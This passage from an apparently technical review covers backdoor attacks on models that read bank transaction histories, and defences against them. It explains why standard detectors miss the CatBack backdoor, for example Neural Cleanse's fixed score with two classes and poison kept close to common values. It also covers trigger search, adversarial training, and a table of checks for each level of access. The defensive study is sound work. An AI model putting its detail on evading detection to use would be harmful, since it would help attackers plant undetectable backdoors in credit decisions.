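| CSO-LLM, free embeddings | 71 of 80 | 1 of 10 | 35 of 40 | 2 of 10 | 20 |
| Shen and colleagues | 21 of 80 | 7 of 10 | 15 of 40 | 9 of 10 | 8 |

The times are for a small model with 600 million parameters. On question topics, the real-token version recovered 55 of the 60 tokens in the three-token triggers, and the 2022 method recovered one. The 2022 method may have done so much worse here than in its original tests because it had no clean models for comparison.

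CSO-LLM has two settings, the layer and the weight $\lambda$. Li and colleagues made copies of the suspect model, planted a known backdoor in ten of them, and fine-tuned another ten on clean data. They then chose the settings that best separated the two groups. A bank could do this with little compute if its network is small.

The penalty has a predictable weakness when the trigger's meaning matches the attacker's label. With the trigger "fabulous magnificent" and the label "positive", both versions missed the backdoor in all ten models. Other words of praise activated this backdoor too, with a median success rate of 42%, compared with 13% for models with the neutral trigger. A filter that removes out-of-place words also stopped the attack. Banks would find it harder to build such a filter for purchases, because an odd purchase stands out less than an odd word.

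Nobody appears to have tried CSO-LLM on event sequences. If the vocabulary has only a few hundred codes, exhaustive search could replace the optimiser for short triggers, but the penalty would still be useful for sorting the results. The penalty requires only the encoder's vectors and some labelled histories.

### Standard defences against CatBack

Tajalli and colleagues tested CatBack, their attack on tables, against four well-known defences:

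- Spectral Signatures examines the internal vectors of the training examples in each class. It removes the examples that lie furthest along the direction in which those vectors vary most.
- Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest trigger that leads to each class and flags a class whose trigger is unusually small.
- Beatrix measures how the activities of a model's neurons vary together and flags a class whose examples differ from the usual pattern.
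- Fine-Pruning removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean data, then trains the rest on clean data.

At a 2% poison rate, Spectral Signatures failed in more than three quarters of cases, even though Tajalli and colleagues gave it the true rate. It did best on bank marketing, the smallest table.

Neural Cleanse and Beatrix never raised an alarm, but this is weak evidence that CatBack is hard to detect. Both defences judge a class by its distance from the median class, relative to the typical distance. Suppose a model has two classes and Neural Cleanse finds triggers of sizes 2 and 10. The median is 6, each size is 4 away from it, and the median distance is also 4. With the usual scaling constant, each class scores

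$$\frac{4}{1.4826\times4}=0.6745 .$$

With only two classes, Neural Cleanse gives a score of about 0.67 whatever the two trigger sizes are, and the alarm threshold is 2. Four of the five tables have two classes, and 11 of the 12 published Neural Cleanse scores on them lie between 0.66 and 0.68. Beatrix's scores are logarithms, and 11 of its 12 are −0.39, the logarithm of 0.6745. Neither defence could have detected a backdoor in these tables. Only the forest data, with seven classes, provided an informative test. The highest scores there were 1.52 for Neural Cleanse and 0.11 for Beatrix, both below the threshold.

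This matters for banks because churn, default and fraud are usually two-class problems. With only two classes, a defender needs a threshold taken from clean models or set in advance. CSO-LLM uses a fixed threshold when there are fewer than five classes.

Fine-Pruning gave mixed results. Tajalli and colleagues removed 90% of the neurons in the chosen layers and retrained the models for five passes through the data. These attack success rates remained:

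| Dataset | SAINT | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Census income | 84% | 25% |
| Bank marketing | 100% | 23% |
| Forest cover | 66% | 99% |
| Card fraud | 91% | 0.2% |
| HIGGS | 78% | 64% |

On the forest data, pruning also cut the FT-Transformer's clean accuracy from 96% to 79%.

Outlier detection on the training rows did worse. Isolation Forest flagged 520 rows of the census data, as many as the attacker had poisoned, but all the flagged rows were clean. The same method found all the poison that used rare values in the malware experiments of Utomo and colleagues. CatBack keeps its altered rows close to common values, so they don't look unusual.

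These results only partly carry over to event sequences. Spectral Signatures and Beatrix use a model's internal vectors, so a bank could apply them to the output of an encoder. But CatBack spreads small changes over many fields, while a rare code at the end of a history is one distinct change, which may be easier or harder to detect in those vectors. Isolation Forest needs rows of equal length, such as counts of each code, and counts lose the order of events.

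Fine-Pruning might fail for a different reason. If the backdoor is in two rows of the embedding table, the encoder has no altered neurons to prune, and retraining on clean histories may never update those rows.

### Adversarial training and detectors for transactions

Researchers have tested two defences on purchase histories, but only against evasion. Fursov and colleagues first tried adversarial training in 2021. They created altered histories that fooled the model, labelled them correctly and trained the model further with these included. On the second age dataset, the model became resistant to most attacks after training on about 15,000 altered histories, more than three times the number of real histories it had learned from. The attack that samples replacements from a model of typical transactions still worked, though less well.

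The other defence was a separate detector network, which recognised almost all the purchases appended by the gradient attack. It was still at least 97% accurate when the appended purchases came from a model of typical transactions. When the same kind of model replaced purchases inside the history, the detector's accuracy was between 42% and 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. The detector still suits banks, because cardholders can only add purchases to the end of their history.

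The detector's accuracy was measured on data in which half of the histories were altered. If an attacker instead altered 100 histories in 100,000, and the detector were right 99% of the time on both altered and unaltered histories, it would catch 99 of the altered ones and raise 999 false alarms.

Neither experiment shows that these defences stop backdoors. The detector learned from examples of the attacks it had to find, but a defender doesn't know a backdoor's trigger in advance. Adversarial training could remove a backdoor if the search for altered histories found the trigger. If it didn't, the trigger's embedding might stay unchanged, and a full retraining on the poisoned data could plant the backdoor again.

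### What the 2023 competition found

*Designing an attack-defense game* (Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in which teams attacked and defended models that predict credit default. Attackers could change up to ten of a customer's 300 transactions but had to keep the amounts within the normal range for each merchant code. The contest had 58 participants for attack and 42 for defence.

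Attackers who had the model cut its ROC-AUC from about 0.69 to 0.25 in roughly two weeks, so it mostly ranked safe customers as riskier than defaulters. The best attackers lowered the ROC-AUC of models they had not seen by only about 0.05 on average. Zaytsev and colleagues conclude that keeping the model secret is the most effective defence.

They then compared several defences under seven attacks:

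| Model | No attack | Average under attack | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.704 | 0.555 | 0.334 |
| Same network, averaged over nine random samples of each history | 0.713 | 0.708 | 0.698 |
| Five tree-based models | 0.752 | 0.683 | 0.535 |
| Five tree-based models with a filter for suspicious transactions | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.715 |

Averaging is a simple method that takes the mean of the network's nine predictions, each made on a random 90% of the transactions. It was less dependable on churn data, where changing five transactions lowered its score from 0.764 to 0.593. The filtered trees' score fell only from 0.799 to 0.776 in their worst case on that data.

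These lessons don't transfer directly to backdoors. Secrecy gives little protection against an attacker who planted the backdoor, because they already know the trigger. Random sampling keeps a one-code trigger 90% of the time and both codes of a two-code trigger 81% of the time, so most of the nine predictions would still be wrong. The filter was trained on known evasion attacks and checks one transaction at a time, so it could miss a pattern of ordinary purchases. Tree-based models aren't inherently safer, since CatBack succeeded at least 93% of the time against XGBoost.

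Shuffling may be more useful. The winning defence averaged predictions over reordered histories, which did not reduce accuracy on these data. This should disrupt a trigger that works only at the very end of a history, like the one the recurrent network learned from the age data, but it would not disrupt a single code that works in any position.

### Checks for each level of access

Which checks make sense depends on what the attacker could have touched. The times below are for a small network with 344 codes.

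| What the attacker controls | Suitable checks | Cost | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the training data | Compare code counts and labels with an earlier period, then search the trained model for short triggers | A few database queries, 34 seconds for single codes and 3.3 hours for pairs | Long patterns of common codes, and triggers tied to a context |
| The training run | Review the layers, retrain in-house on the same data, and compare the two models' answers and weights | At least one training run, and several to measure how much clean models differ | A backdoor that comes from the data, because both models will have it |
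| The finished model | Check the file's fingerprint, search for short triggers, and use trigger inversion for longer ones | Seconds for the fingerprint, up to a day for inversion, and clean models to set a threshold | A backdoor already present when the bank approved the file, if its trigger escapes the search |

A bank could use all of these methods on the small networks that Ermilova and colleagues attacked. Retraining is much less practical for a model like PRAGMA, and a bank that outsourced training to save computing power may be unable to retrain at all. The main option is then to search for triggers, at least among merchant codes. Log operators can also filter their training data, and shops can count which items directly follow each other.

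A bank can also protect individual decisions by scoring each customer again without the last two purchases. If the decision changes, a person can review the case. This doubles the number of evaluations and would catch many appended triggers, whether planted or natural. It would also flag honest customers whose latest purchases matter, and nobody appears to have measured how many.

When a search finds a suspicious code, the training histories that contain it can help explain it. If many of them are recent and share a label that doesn't match the customers' records, someone has probably poisoned the data. If the histories look normal and the code has no unusual effect on clean models, someone may have tampered with the training run or the model file.
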